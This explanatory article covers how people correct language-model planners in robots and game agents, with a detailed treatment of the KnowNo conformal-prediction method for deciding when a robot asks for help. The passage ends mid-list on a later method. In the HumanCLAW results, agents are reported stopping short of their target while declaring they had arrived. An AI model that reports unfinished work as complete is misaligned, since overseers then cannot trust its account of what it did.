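# Human feedback in embodied language-model agents: when and how people are asked to correct plans

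## How language models run robots and game agents, and where people step in

An embodied agent is a robot, or a character in a game or simulated world, that perceives its surroundings and acts on them through a body. Since about 2022, researchers have used large language models, and vision-language models that also take in images, to direct these agents. A person gives an instruction in ordinary words, and the model turns it into steps the agent can carry out. These agents still misread instructions, choose steps that cannot work, and fail at steps that should have worked, so people answer their questions, point out wrong steps, or take the controls themselves.

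### The planning loop

Most of these systems combine a planner with a list of skills. The planner is a language model (or vision-language model) that chooses the agent's next step or sequence of steps from that list. A skill is a ready-made low-level behaviour, such as "pick up the cup", that carries out one step of the plan. Each skill has its own controller, so the planner does not compute how a joint should turn.

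Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, built an early version, SayCan, for a mobile robot in a real kitchen. Suppose a person asks it for a cup. For every skill on the list the system computes two probabilities. A language model estimates how likely the skill is to be a sensible next step for the instruction, and a value function, which the robot learned by practice in simulation, estimates how likely the skill is to succeed from the robot's present situation. The robot then runs the skill with the largest product:

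p(skill succeeds | present state) × p(skill is the right next step | instruction)

Suppose the language model gives "pick up the cup" a score of 0.6 and "find a cup" 0.3. With no cup in view, picking one up has perhaps a 0.05 chance of success and searching has 0.9. Multiplying each score by its chance of success gives 0.03 and 0.27, so the robot searches. The system adds "find a cup" to the record of steps taken and scores the list again. Now that a cup is in view, "pick up the cup" scores highest, and the process repeats until the highest-scoring entry is "done". On 101 kitchen tasks, weighting by feasibility nearly doubled performance over the language model alone.

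SayCan's language model wasn't told whether a skill had worked, and grasps often miss. *Physical AI*, a survey of learning robots by Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), uses a missed grasp as a running example, in which the gripper closes but the cup is still on the counter. The robot's estimate of the cup's position may have been out of date, the grip may have been unsuitable, or the motion may have come too late. Because the gripper can close without holding the cup, something has to check whether the grasp worked.

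*Inner Monologue* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2022) adds that check to the loop. After each skill, the system adds text about the outcome to the planner's prompt. This text comes from a scene description and a success detector, a classifier that labels the last skill as a success or failure. If the prompt shows that the grasp failed, the planner can try again or choose another cup. The cycle of instruction, observation, plan step, skill and new observation repeats until the task ends.

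Feedback raised success rates, but the gain varied by task and type of feedback. In simulation with random disturbances, a robot arm successfully put blocks into bowls of the same colour in 56% of trials when its planner had only a list of objects, 70% when the planner also got success reports, and 82% when it instead got a running account of the sub-goals already reached. For stacking all the blocks, the rates were 4%, 10% and 26%.

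Minecraft, a game in which players dig up materials and craft tools from them, requires longer chains of steps. To craft a stone pickaxe, the agent must mine three logs, turn them into planks, make sticks and a crafting table, craft a wooden pickaxe, mine three blocks of cobblestone with it, and combine the cobblestone with two more sticks. If the planner leaves out the wooden pickaxe, the agent digs at the rock with its bare hands and collects nothing.

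In *Describe, Explain, Plan and Select* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2023), a module called the descriptor turns the agent's inventory and the failed goal into text. The language model uses that text to explain the error, such as a missing pickaxe, and then rewrites the plan. When several sub-goals could come next, a small trained network picks the one it predicts the agent will reach soonest. On 71 Minecraft tasks, this method succeeded nearly twice as often as earlier language-model planners.

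Feedback is easy to get in Minecraft, the game used in *VOYAGER* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023). The planner writes each skill as a short program. When a program fails, the planner's next prompt includes an exact message, for instance that the agent needs two more planks. A second copy of the model checks whether the task is complete, and no person takes part. A robot in a kitchen has no inventory list to read, so it depends on cameras and classifiers that can be wrong.

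### Skills or movements

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a single network that takes images and an instruction and outputs robot actions. Given "pick up the cup", it produces the arm's motions directly, without first selecting from a list of named skills.

Many robots combine the two. *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a common design for humanoids in which a vision-language model interprets the request, a VLA turns it into commands, and a controller keeps the whole body coordinated. The *HomeBody* system removes the VLA, and OpenAI's GPT Astra instead calls skills for navigating, picking, placing and opening drawers on a Unitree G1 humanoid. In a kitchen new to the system, a person asked for some medicine that was out of sight. The robot used images it had stored while exploring to find the right drawer, then opened it and handed over the medicine.

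A person can read a list of skill names and object to one of them ("not that cup"), but a VLA produces no such list. Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *What Language Does and What the Evidence Supports*, a review of 105 papers, that these networks bind language and motion tightly, which makes it harder to inspect what the words contribute. A person who dislikes what a VLA is doing can change its instruction or intervene in the movement itself. The review also describes Hi Robot, an arrangement between the two, in which a planner turns a person's interjections into new commands for the network that moves the arm.

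### Where people step in

A person can step in at four points. Before the task starts, the person can set limits ("use a mug, and leave the glasses alone") or review the plan. Once the agent is running, it may ask about a step, for example when it has found two cups and cannot tell which one the person means. A clarification is the person's answer to an agent's question about what is wanted or what is true. During a movement, a person who sees the gripper heading for the rim may call out "lower" or steer the arm with a joystick. Taking direct control for a time, as with the joystick, is called a takeover. After a failure, the person can explain what went wrong, show the right grasp or hand over the cup.

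A correction is a person's statement or demonstration that a plan, step or movement should change, such as saying "lower". People can give corrections without being asked, so it helps to distinguish agent-initiated help, which the agent requests, from human-initiated help, which a person watching the agent decides to give. Agent-initiated help works without requiring a person to watch, but it arrives only if the agent detects that it has a problem. Human-initiated help can catch errors that the agent has missed.

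An agent may also need help for two different reasons, ambiguity and incapability. If there are two cups on the counter, the agent does not know which one the person wants, and a one-word answer is enough to tell it. If the only cup is on a shelf beyond its reach, the agent knows what the person wants but cannot get it, and an answer from the person would not change that.

A robot that asks for help too often burdens the operator with work, and one that asks too late ends up stuck or past recovery. The KnowNo method asks when its prediction set, the candidate next steps it cannot rule out, contains more than one step. It uses a calibration set of labelled example situations to fix the threshold for keeping a step in the prediction set. Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, use records of past interventions to train a robot to judge when to ask.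 The records include how much each intervention helped and how well the robot was doing alone. The usual measure is the help rate, the share of steps, or of whole tasks, in which the agent asks a person for help. The two versions can differ widely, since an agent that asks once in every ten-step task has a help rate of 10% by steps and 100% by tasks.

Zou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Based Human-Agent Collaboration and Interaction Systems*, a survey that also covers agents without bodies, sort human feedback into four types. Applied to the cup, they look like this:

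| Type | What the person provides | Example | Strength and weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluative | A rating, a ranking, or right/wrong | "That was the wrong cup." | Easy to collect; a weak guide to what should change |
| Corrective | A direct fix | "Take the blue one instead." | A clear signal; more effort for the person |
| Guidance | Instructions, critiques or demonstrations, offered unprompted | Showing how to hold a thin handle | Conveys complex goals; the person must be clear about them |
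| Implicit | Behaviour from which the agent draws inferences | The person keeps moving the glasses out of reach | Costs the person nothing extra; easy to misread |

A correction, as defined above, can fall under either of the two middle types. The survey also sorts feedback by how much of the task it covers, from a verdict on the whole task to a remark on a single part, and by timing. Feedback before the task can prevent serious errors, but the person has to think ahead. Feedback during the task lets the agent adapt at once if the person is notified in time and the interface is responsive. Feedback afterwards doesn't interrupt the task but comes too late to correct it. Zou and colleagues also distinguish "lazy" users, who offer little beyond a verdict, from "informative" ones, who demonstrate, refine or take over part of the work.

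Much of what these papers call feedback comes from the environment rather than a person, such as error messages, inventories and the output of success detectors. A planner often receives this feedback as a line of text in its prompt, the same form in which it receives a person's remark. In *Inner Monologue*, the planner can ask a question about the scene that either a person or an image-recognition model could answer, though Huang and colleagues had only people answer in their experiments. A detector can establish that the gripper is empty, but not which cup the person had in mind.

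Feedback from any source is useful only if it changes behaviour, and rewriting a plan after a correction does not show that the robot will act differently. Of the 105 papers, Guo and colleagues found 30 in which an observed outcome led to a revision that changed a later action.

### Test beds, and where agents stand in 2026

A few test beds recur in this research.

- *ALFWorld* (2020) turns household chores into a text game, in which the planner reads a description of the room and replies with a skill such as opening a cabinet or heating an object.
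- Minecraft tests long chains of dependent steps; a diamond takes at least 13 sub-goals in the right order.
- Habitat is a simulator of furnished homes, and its third version, which *Habitat 3.0* (2023) presents, lets live people control human avatars alongside the robots.
- Tabletop set-ups give a robot arm blocks, bowls or food items to sort and stack.
- Kitchen set-ups add a moving base, drawers and counters.

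In many experiments, the help comes from a simulated user, which is a script or language model that answers in place of a person. A simulated user costs less than a live participant and can keep answering questions for longer.

*Embodied Agents Take Control* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested fourteen general-purpose models using a single camera view and, for following routes, four actions: forward, left, right and stop. The models had no map, and the researchers had not trained them for the task. On R2R-CE, a benchmark in which the agent follows a written route through a simulated building and must stop at the right place, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded in 83% of episodes and a human tester in 94%. On RxR-CE, a related benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 89% and the tester 83%. Each comparison rests on 100 episodes and one tester, so the results support "about human level"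 but not a finer ranking.

The agent only has to reach a place, without grasping anything, and its body is little more than a moving camera. When the same interface was used on a four-legged robot, the agent sometimes turned too early and got the robot's rear, which it could not see, stuck in a doorway.

*HumanCLAW* (Siyao, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tests how well vision-language models control a simulated human figure. In its benchmark, built on Habitat, the figure must find an object, walk up to it and, if it is a bed, couch or toilet, sit on it. Every half second the model picks a skill such as walking, turning or sitting, with a distance, angle or height. The simulator keeps the figure balanced, so failures reflect the model's choices rather than stumbles. The best of nine models, Google's Gemini 3.1, found the target in 64.9% of episodes and stopped within 20 centimetres of it in 42.4%.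 It sat on the target in 16.8% of the episodes that required sitting.

Part of the gap comes from the choice of models, since the nine that HumanCLAW tested do not include those that scored highest on navigation. But the difference in task difficulty explains more of it, since even the same model, GPT-5.5, scored 46% on R2R-CE and 3.4% on sitting.

Across all nine models, 68% of the episodes in which the agent found its target still ended without a successful approach. In 30% of those failures, the agent stopped too far away and declared that it had arrived. In another 20%, it reached the target but kept walking, and in 14% it was stuck against an obstacle and kept issuing commands to move forward. Of the attempts that reached a seat and then failed, 58% ended with the agent sitting down where there was no seat. An agent that doesn't detect such an error has no reason to ask for help, so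 unless a sensor reports the problem, a person has to be watching to notice it.

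## Asking when several next steps remain plausible: the KnowNo method

An agent that asks for help needs a rule for when to ask. Having the planner state whether it is certain is unreliable, because language models often give wrong answers with high confidence, and a prompt that makes a planner more cautious can lead it to ask about nearly everything. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, designed KnowNo to provide a statistical guarantee. The user picks a success rate, such as 85%, and KnowNo calculates how readily the robot must ask to reach that rate in situations like those in its calibration set. The method is also designed to keep the amount of help low.

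### From an instruction to a question

Suppose a person tells a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but there is a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter. The metal one could damage the microwave or start a fire. KnowNo handles the instruction in five steps.

1. The planner receives a text prompt with a list of the objects in view, the instruction, and a few worked examples from other scenes. It writes four possible next steps that differ in meaning.
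2. The program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", shuffles the five and labels them A to E.
3. A second prompt shows the planner all five and asks for the letter of the correct one. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), so the program reads off the probabilities of the five letters.
4. The program keeps every option whose probability reaches a threshold. These options form the prediction set.
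5. If the set holds exactly one option, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person.

In Ren and colleagues' illustration, putting the plastic bowl in the microwave scores 0.44 and putting the metal bowl in scores 0.41. Two options that involve the waste bins score 0.08 and 0.03. The threshold is 0.21, so both microwave options stay, and the planner asks whether to use the plastic bowl or the metal one. A robot that always took the top option would have chosen correctly, but by a margin of only 0.03.

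The person picks an option from the set. If the set includes "not listed" and that is the right answer, the person says what the robot should do instead. If the set doesn't include the right answer, the person is supposed to stop the robot.

### Why the planner picks a letter

A more obvious approach is to have the planner score each step as a sentence. The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it:

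p(sentence) = p(token 1) × p(token 2 | token 1) × … × p(token k | tokens 1 to k−1)

A sentence's score is the product of its token probabilities, which are almost always below 1, so long sentences tend to score lower than short ones. If every token had a probability of 0.8, a step of five tokens would score 0.33 and a step of ten tokens 0.11, despite equal confidence in each token. Paraphrases also lower scores. "Open the top drawer and put the sponge in it" can be worded in several ways, which split the probability of the same action between them. A low score for each wording would then reflect uncertainty about phrasing, which doesn't affect what the robot should do.

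With multiple choice, every answer is a single letter, and the options already differ in meaning. Ren and colleagues compared the approaches on simulated table-top tasks, using the same calibration procedure and a target success rate of 85%. The table gives the help rates, which are the same per step and per task because each task has one planning step.

| What the instruction leaves unclear | Variance in option length | Letters (KnowNo) | Sentence probability | Sentence probability adjusted for length |
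|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which object (attribute) | 1.52 | 18% | 32% | 36% |
| Where to put it (spatial) | 2.81 | 69% | 82% | 88% |
| How many objects (numeric) | 8.51 | 79% | 100% | 100% |

Options for the numeric tasks vary most in length, because a step that moves three bowls names all three. With sentence scores, the average prediction set for these tasks contained about four of the five options, and the robot asked for help every time. Adjusting for length didn't help, so length bias can't be the whole explanation. Ren and colleagues suggest that the multiple-choice format also gets more accurate probabilities from the model.

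### Setting the threshold

A planner's probabilities aren't reliable. An option with a probability of 0.44 may be right far more or less than 44% of the time. KnowNo therefore sets its threshold using conformal prediction, a statistical method from the late 1990s that uses past cases to turn unreliable scores into prediction sets with a known error rate.

The past cases are the N labelled examples in the calibration set, and labelling them takes hours. For each example i, the program computes a score:

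s_i = 1 − p(correct option in example i)

A high score means that the planner gave the right answer little probability. The program sorts the scores from smallest to largest and takes the one in position

k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉

where ε is the error rate the user will accept and the brackets mean "round up". The score in that position is called q̂; in statistical terms, it is the k/N empirical quantile of the scores. In a new situation, the prediction set contains every option y for which

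p(y) ≥ 1 − q̂

In an invented example, a calibration set has 19 kitchen scenes and the user accepts an error rate of 0.15. Then k = 20 × 0.85 = 17, so the 17th smallest score sets the threshold. If that score is 0.70, an option needs a probability of at least 0.30 to stay. In a new scene, the planner gives 0.48 to the blue cup, 0.41 to the white cup, 0.06 to a glass, 0.03 to "not listed" and 0.02 to opening a cupboard. The two cups stay, and the robot asks which one the person wants. If the blue cup had a probability of 0.90, it would be the only option left and the robot would pick it up.

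To see why this works, add the score of the correct option in the new scene to the 19 calibration scores. The robot doesn't know this score, but it has one. If the new scene comes from the same source as the others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking (ignoring ties). In 17 of those 20 places, it is no higher than the 17th smallest calibration score, which means that the correct option is in the prediction set. The chance of this is 17/20, or 85%. In general it is k/(N + 1), which is at least 1 − ε because k was rounded up. This chance is called the coverage:

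P(correct option is in the prediction set) ≥ 1 − ε

*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) gives this proof and adds an upper limit. If no scores are tied, coverage exceeds 1 − ε by at most 1/(N + 1), which is five percentage points with 19 examples and about a quarter of a point with 400. This limits how overcautious the rule can be, but a very small calibration set can still force the robot to ask every time. With 19 examples and an accepted error rate of 1%, k is 20, but there is no 20th score, so the rule keeps every option.

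The proof doesn't depend on how good the planner's probabilities are. If they were random noise, the sets would still contain the right option often enough, but only because they would be large. Better probabilities give smaller sets at the same coverage. Mullen and Manocha (2024), in *LAP, Using Action Feasibility for Improved Uncertainty Alignment*, start from the observation that KnowNo does nothing to improve the probabilities beyond using a multiple-choice format.

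The 85% is also an average over all possible calibration sets. A robot has only one set, and an unlucky draw can put the threshold too high. In the invented example, coverage would vary between sets of 19 scenes with a standard deviation of about eight percentage points. According to Angelopoulos and Bates, 1,000 examples and a 90% target typically give coverage between 88% and 92%. Ren and colleagues used 400 examples and chose a stricter error rate for the formula, so that 99% of calibration sets would deliver the coverage the user asked for. For a target of 85%, this means calibrating as if the target were about 89%.

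### From coverage to completed tasks

If people answer accurately, the coverage guarantee also sets a minimum rate of correct plans. If the set of options contains only the right step, the robot carries it out. If it also contains other steps, the person picks the right one. The robot can fail only when the right step is missing from the set, which happens in at most a fraction ε of situations, so the rate of correct plans is at least 1 − ε.

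The guarantee counts two different outcomes as failures. If the set contains a single wrong option, the robot carries it out without asking, and could put a metal bowl in the microwave. If the set contains several options, all of them wrong, the person sees them and can stop the robot.

Sometimes more than one step is acceptable, as when a person asks for a soda and would take either a Coke or a Sprite. In these cases, KnowNo calibrates by treating the acceptable option with the highest probability as the correct one. The guarantee is then that the set contains at least one acceptable option. The robot still asks if both drinks are in the set, even though the person would accept either.

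### Tasks with several steps

Many tasks need several decisions, and applying the rule separately to each would weaken the guarantee. If three independent steps each had 85% coverage, all three would be covered only 61% of the time. Steps within a task also aren't independent, because the robot's earlier actions change what it sees next, so they don't meet the ranking argument's condition that new cases resemble the old ones.

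Ren and colleagues solve this by treating a whole task as one example. Each task in the calibration set is a sequence of situations with the correct step marked in each, and its score comes from the step at which the planner gave the correct option the least probability:

p(sequence) = the lowest p(correct option) over all steps

If the correct steps of a three-step task have probabilities of 0.90, 0.35 and 0.70, the sequence gets the lowest of these, 0.35, and its calibration score is 1 − 0.35 = 0.65. The program then calculates q̂ as before, using one score per task.

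The robot can apply the same threshold at each step as it comes, even though it can't see future steps and so can't compute the sequence's lowest probability in advance. This works because the lowest probability in a sequence is above the threshold exactly when every probability in it is. If the sequence as a whole is covered, every step in it is covered too.

The calibration sequences only cover situations that follow correct steps, so they don't include one where the robot has already put an egg on the wrong plate. The proof still holds, because a task with a wrong step already counts as a failure. However, the hardest step of each calibration task determines the threshold, which makes it more lenient. More options therefore stay in the set at easier steps, and the robot may ask when it doesn't need to.

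If several steps are acceptable, the person must choose the one the planner ranks highest, because the calibration follows the path that takes this option each time. Ren and colleagues list the options in ranked order to make this easier.

### The 2023 experiments

The experiments used PaLM 2-L, a Google language model from 2023, unless noted otherwise. The help rates below reflect the models of that time. A planner with better probabilities would need to ask fewer questions to meet the same target.

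Ren and colleagues compared KnowNo with five other ways of deciding when to ask:

- Simple Set adds options in order of probability until their total passes the target, trusting the planner's probabilities as they are.
- Ensemble Set does the same but replaces the probabilities with the share of 20 differently worded prompts in which the planner chose each option.
- Prompt Set has the planner list the options that could be correct.
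- Binary has the planner label its own choice "certain" or "uncertain".
- No Help always carries out the top option.

The simulated tasks involved a robot arm, three blocks and three bowls. Each instruction was vague in one of three ways: it used the word "receptacle" for a bowl, asked for "a few" blocks, or said to put a block "next to" a bowl when the person had a particular side in mind. Each method was tested in 200 trials per setting, with a target success rate of 85%. KnowNo came closest to the target overall, while Prompt Set reached only 35% success on the spatial instructions. As the target varied, KnowNo needed less help than Simple Set to reach the same success rate, up to 24% less at some success levels.

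Two of the simpler methods did well under some conditions. Binary performed favourably at certain success levels, but the user can't adjust it to reach a different one. Ensemble Set achieved high success with little help when the target was modest, but it took 20 times the computing time. In some scenes, none of its 20 prompts produced the right option. That option then had a probability of zero, so lowering the threshold couldn't include it.

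#### Sorting food

A real robot arm sorted three toy foods onto two plates according to a person's likes and dislikes. The prompt included only some of these preferences, so the planner often lacked the information to place an item correctly. A simulated user with a fixed list of preferences answered the questions. The target success rate was 75%, and KnowNo and Simple Set each ran 50 trials. In earlier simulations, Ren and colleagues had tuned Simple Set to make as many planning errors as KnowNo, so that the two differed mainly in how much human help they used.

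| Method | Correct plans | Completed tasks | Average set size | Help rate by steps | Help rate by tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 1.72 | 58% | 92% |
| Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 2.04 | 72% | 100% |
| No Help | 41% | 38% | – | 0% | 0% |

KnowNo asked for help at 58% of steps but in 92% of tasks, close to the 93% expected for three items that each independently have a 58% chance of prompting a question. The 92% figure matters more to someone who wants to leave the room while the robot works. With this help, the robot completed 74% of the tasks.

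When Ren and colleagues gave Simple Set the same 75% target as KnowNo, it asked for help at 87% of steps. They had to lower its target to 58% to match KnowNo's planning errors.

#### Working in a kitchen

The kitchen robot had a moving base, and its tasks included fetching objects, putting them in drawers and throwing them away. Some instructions were clear ("Bring me a Coke"), some left out which drawer to use, and some required common sense, such as working out that "it is rotten" refers to the apple, not the bottled water. Each task had one planning step, so again there is only one help rate. The target was 85%.

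| Method and model | Correct plans | Completed tasks | Average set size | Help rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo, PaLM 2-L | 87% | 76% | 2.22 | 67% |
| Simple Set, PaLM 2-L | 87% | 75% | 2.38 | 81% |
| No Help, PaLM 2-L | 62% | 51% | – | 0% |
| KnowNo, GPT-3.5 | 87% | not run on the robot | 2.50 | 86% |

The robot asked in 67% of tasks, and asking raised the share of correct plans by 25 points, from 62% to 87%. So in most of the tasks where it asked, the answer didn't change the outcome, usually because the robot's top option was already acceptable. *Introspective Planning* (2024) retested KnowNo and likewise found that success matched the target but that the robot asked too often when the instruction was clear.

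GPT-3.5, the weaker planner in the table, favoured the letters D and E over A and B, whatever the options were. This bias made its probabilities less reliable, so the correct option often scored low in the calibration set. That lowered the threshold, and more wrong options passed it. The share of correct plans stayed above the target, so success rates alone would not show a difference between the two models, but the help rate was 86% with GPT-3.5, compared with 67% with the stronger planner.

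Ren and colleagues also tested two arms side by side, where an instruction might not specify which arm should act. Every instruction was deliberately ambiguous. The robot's plans were correct 84% of the time, against a target of 85%, and it got help in 92% of tasks. On the real arms, it succeeded in nine out of ten trials and asked for help in nine.

### Smaller sets don't always mean fewer questions

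Ren and colleagues define minimal help as the smallest average number of options shown to the person. If the planner's probabilities were accurate, KnowNo's rule would achieve that minimum. But a person may care more about how often the robot interrupts, which it does whenever more than one option remains.

Two methods can have the same average set size but ask for help at different rates. In two hypothetical scenes, one method might produce two options each time, while another produces one option in one scene and three in the other. Both average two options, but the first method asks twice and the second asks once. Cutting a set from four options to two makes the question easier to answer, but the robot still has to ask it.

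In the kitchen tests, Ren and colleagues also tried a version of PaLM 2-L with extra training to follow instructions. The average set shrank from 2.22 options to 1.86, but the help rate stayed at 67%. The extra training mostly eliminated sets of three or four options, many of which presumably became sets of two.

Wang, Sun and Dobriban (2025), in *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction*, measured the trade-off on MMLU, a test of multiple-choice exam questions with four options each. They compared the kind of score KnowNo uses with one designed to leave a single option as often as possible, both at 95% coverage. The KnowNo type left slightly fewer options on average (2.43 against 2.48), but it left more than one option in 67.5% of exam questions, against 58.7% for the alternative. A robot using the alternative would therefore have asked for help less often. However, a rule designed only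 to minimize how often the robot asks would keep either the top option alone or all of them, so when the robot did ask, its question wouldn't narrow down the options.

### What the guarantee assumes

KnowNo's guarantee is a theorem, so it holds whenever its four assumptions hold. All four would be hard to satisfy for a robot in someone's home.

**New situations resemble the calibration set.** The ranking argument holds only if the new scene comes from the same source as the calibration scenes. This was true in the experiments because Ren and colleagues generated the test and calibration scenes from the same templates, separately for each kind of ambiguity. A threshold from the attribute tasks, where the robot rarely needed to ask, would probably be too strict for the spatial ones. Ren and colleagues suggest that a home robot could collect its examples with the person it will serve, but homes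 and habits change afterwards.

Evidence from text tasks suggests the problem is real. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) used conformal prediction to filter false statements from language models' answers. When the calibration data came from a different source than the test data, the guarantee frequently failed on all three datasets with one of the scoring models. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) showed on MMLU that weighting calibration examples by their similarity to the new case can recover some of the loss, though neither study involved robots.

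Even when the source stays the same, the guarantee covers only the average. Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of a method that is always right for a group making up 90% of cases and always wrong for the other 10%, which still has 90% coverage. The kitchen instructions came in seven equally common types, one of which involved possible dangers such as the metal bowl. A robot could get every instruction of that type wrong, about 14% of the total, and still meet its 85% target if it got nearly all the others right. Errors also count equally toward the target, whether the robot starts a fire or brings the wrong brand of crisps.

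The only option in a set can also be a lucky guess. In one kitchen scene with a Coke, a Sprite and two drawers, a person asked the robot to put the soda in the drawer. KnowNo kept only one option, putting the Coke in the top drawer. The person wanted this, but the instruction didn't specify which soda or which drawer. Ren and colleagues attribute the choice of drawer to the model's bias towards top drawers. If the person had meant the other drawer, the robot would have made a mistake without asking.

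The theorem assumes that the list of objects given to the planner describes the scene correctly. In the sorting task, the detector had trouble telling peanut butter from a meat patty because both are dark, so Ren and colleagues stopped putting the two on the table together. A planner can also add errors. Mullen and Manocha describe a case in which a person asks for a coffee cup and the planner offers "pick up coffee cup" as an option, although the list contains no such object.

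KnowNo's guarantee covers only the choice of the right step, not whether the robot can carry it out. In the sorting task, the arm failed only once in KnowNo's 50 trials, helped by clear tape that smoothed the surfaces of toys such as the donut and the waffle for the suction gripper. The kitchen robot's skills succeeded about 86% of the time, which explains most of the drop from 87% correct plans to 76% completed tasks, nine points below the success rate the user had asked for. Asking more questions about which bowl to use wouldn't have closed that gap, because the failures came from the robot's limited skills rather than from ambiguity.

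KnowNo's step from coverage to task success assumes that the person always picks the right option, and stops the robot if the right option isn't there. A wrong answer to a necessary question causes a failure even though the right option was in the set, and the calibration doesn't account for such errors.

Later researchers have built on the same rule despite these limits. *CoFineLLM* (2025) still scores a task by its worst step but trains the planner to produce smaller sets. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) applies the threshold to a vision-language model that checks a robot's proposed actions before the robot moves.

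## Keeping the guarantee with fewer questions

A planner with better scores can keep KnowNo's guarantee with fewer questions. Suppose the user accepts an error rate of 15%. If a planner gives the correct option a probability of 0.60 or more in 85% of the calibration examples, the threshold ends up near 0.60. Two options can't both reach 0.60, because the probabilities add up to one, so the robot asks only when no option reaches it. If a weaker planner gives the correct option only 0.10 or more in 85% of the examples, the threshold is about 0.10, and wrong options will often pass. Both robots meet the target, but the second one asks far more often.

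Researchers have improved the scores through prompting and training. They have also changed what the robot does with a large set and what the calibration measures.

### Reasoning before scoring

In *Introspective Planning*, the planner writes down what is ambiguous or unsafe about an instruction before it scores the options. To prepare, a person marks every valid option in a collection of example tasks. A language model receives each task with the marks and explains why those options are valid. The program stores each explanation, indexed by the meaning of the task's instruction.

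When a new instruction arrives, the program retrieves the three stored examples closest to it in meaning and adds them to the prompt. The planner proposes options, reasons about which ones are valid, and then picks a letter. Calibration works as in KnowNo, except that the reasoning is part of the prompt.

The main test used GPT-4 Turbo on 200 kitchen tasks, some with added hazards such as a plastic tray near an oven. The target success rate was 85%.

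| Measure | KnowNo | Introspective, calibrated | Introspective, uncalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success (right option in the set) | 84.5% | 87.5% | 96.5% |
| Help rate by tasks | 77.5% | 63.0% | 67.5% |
| Asked although the instruction was clear | 51.3% | 6.4% | 0% |
| Wrong when it acted without asking | 35.3% | 21.6% | 3.8% |

The clearest gain is on unambiguous instructions, where KnowNo asked for help about half the time. But the robot made the most serious error, choosing an unsafe action without asking, in 1.5% of tasks, compared with 1.0% for KnowNo. Like KnowNo's, this calibration doesn't account for how serious each mistake is.

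The uncalibrated version, in which the planner lists the valid options, did better on most measures but has no guarantee. It may have done better partly because the calibrated version makes the planner spread its probability over single letters, as if only one option could be right. *Introspective Planning* also tried calibrating over whole combinations of options, but the resulting sets were too large to be useful.

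The person's marks help because they show the model the correct answers before it writes its reasoning. When a similar method retrieved reasoning that the model had written without seeing those answers, the reasoning was often misleading, and after calibration the robot asked about clear instructions much more often than with introspective planning. About 100 stored tasks gave satisfactory results, and results improved little beyond 200.

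### Training for small sets

*CoFineLLM* changes the planner itself. During training, the program regularly recalculates the calibrated threshold, δ. It then adjusts the model to reduce this loss:

loss = cross-entropy + λ × average of [ψ × max(0, p_rival − δ)]

Cross-entropy is the usual penalty for giving the correct option a low probability. In the second term, p_rival is the highest probability of any wrong option, and λ sets the term's weight. The factor ψ is close to 1 when the correct option is in the set and close to 0 when it isn't, so the extra penalty applies only when the set contains both the correct option and a wrong one. If δ is 0.20 and the strongest wrong option has probability 0.35, the penalty is about 0.15, and it disappears once that probability falls to 0.20. If the correct option is missing from the set, only the cross-entropy penalty applies, so the model learns to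 include the correct option before it learns to exclude the others.

An earlier loss function, designed for image classifiers, penalised large sets but had no cross-entropy term. It failed here because the untrained planner was confidently wrong, which left the training signal close to zero, so the planner kept asking for help at every step.

The tests used Gemma3-1B, a small language model, in a grid world where an agent fetches keys, balls and boxes. At each step the planner chooses one of six actions, such as "turn left" or "pick up". Before training, the agent asked at every step. The table compares ordinary fine-tuning, which uses cross-entropy alone, with CoFineLLM. Each model was trained once, with a 95% target for CoFineLLM.

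| Target | Help rate by steps: ordinary | Help rate by steps: CoFineLLM | Help rate by tasks: ordinary | Help rate by tasks: CoFineLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 3.7% | 1.0% | 23.7% | 7.8% |
| 90% | 7.2% | 4.4% | 40.0% | 29.7% |
| 95% | 12.7% | 9.7% | 58.8% | 50.2% |
| 96% | 14.4% | 13.3% | 62.2% | 61.7% |

Ordinary fine-tuning on 4,000 solved tasks accounts for most of the drop from 100%. The extra term helps most when the target is modest and hardly at all at 96%. At a 95% target, the agent still asks for help in half of its tasks, so a person would have to stay nearby.

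### Trying another sub-task first

A robot that is unsure about one part of a mission can sometimes do a different part instead. Wang, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Temporal Logic Planning using Large Language Models*, use this idea in a planner called HERACLEs. The user writes the mission in linear temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "eventually" and "until", and describes each sub-task in ordinary words. In one example, the robot must bring a pen to location D, but only after it has brought either a drink or an apple to location E:

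eventually(pen) and [not(pen) until (drink or apple)]

A conventional search program reads the formula and chooses the next sub-task, and a language model plans the steps. Suppose the program chooses the drink sub-task, and the prediction set for the first step contains both "go to A" and "go to D". The robot then requests another sub-task, such as the apple, and carries on if each prediction set for it contains only one action. The robot asks a person only when no alternative sub-task is left.

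Wang and colleagues report that their method asks for help much less often than KnowNo at the same mission success rate. They attribute this mainly to the formula, which breaks the mission into smaller tasks that a language model handles more reliably. KnowNo received the same missions in plain language and had to work out the order of the tasks itself. The lower help rate therefore depends on having someone who can write the formula, and switching sub-tasks helps only if the mission allows alternatives.

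### Telling ambiguity from incapability

The methods described so far calibrate the choice of step and assume that the robot will carry out the chosen step successfully. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* does not make that assumption. Its method, uncertainty-aware policy steering (UPS), checks what the robot's movements would achieve before the robot makes them.

1. The robot's movement policy, a trained network that generates arm motions, produces ten candidate motions for the current scene.
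2. A world model, a network that predicts future camera images, plays each motion forward. The policy plans only a moment ahead, so the two networks take turns until the outcome is visible.
3. A vision-language model describes each predicted outcome in a sentence, such as "the robot puts the cup in the left bin". The program merges duplicates and adds the option "none of the above".
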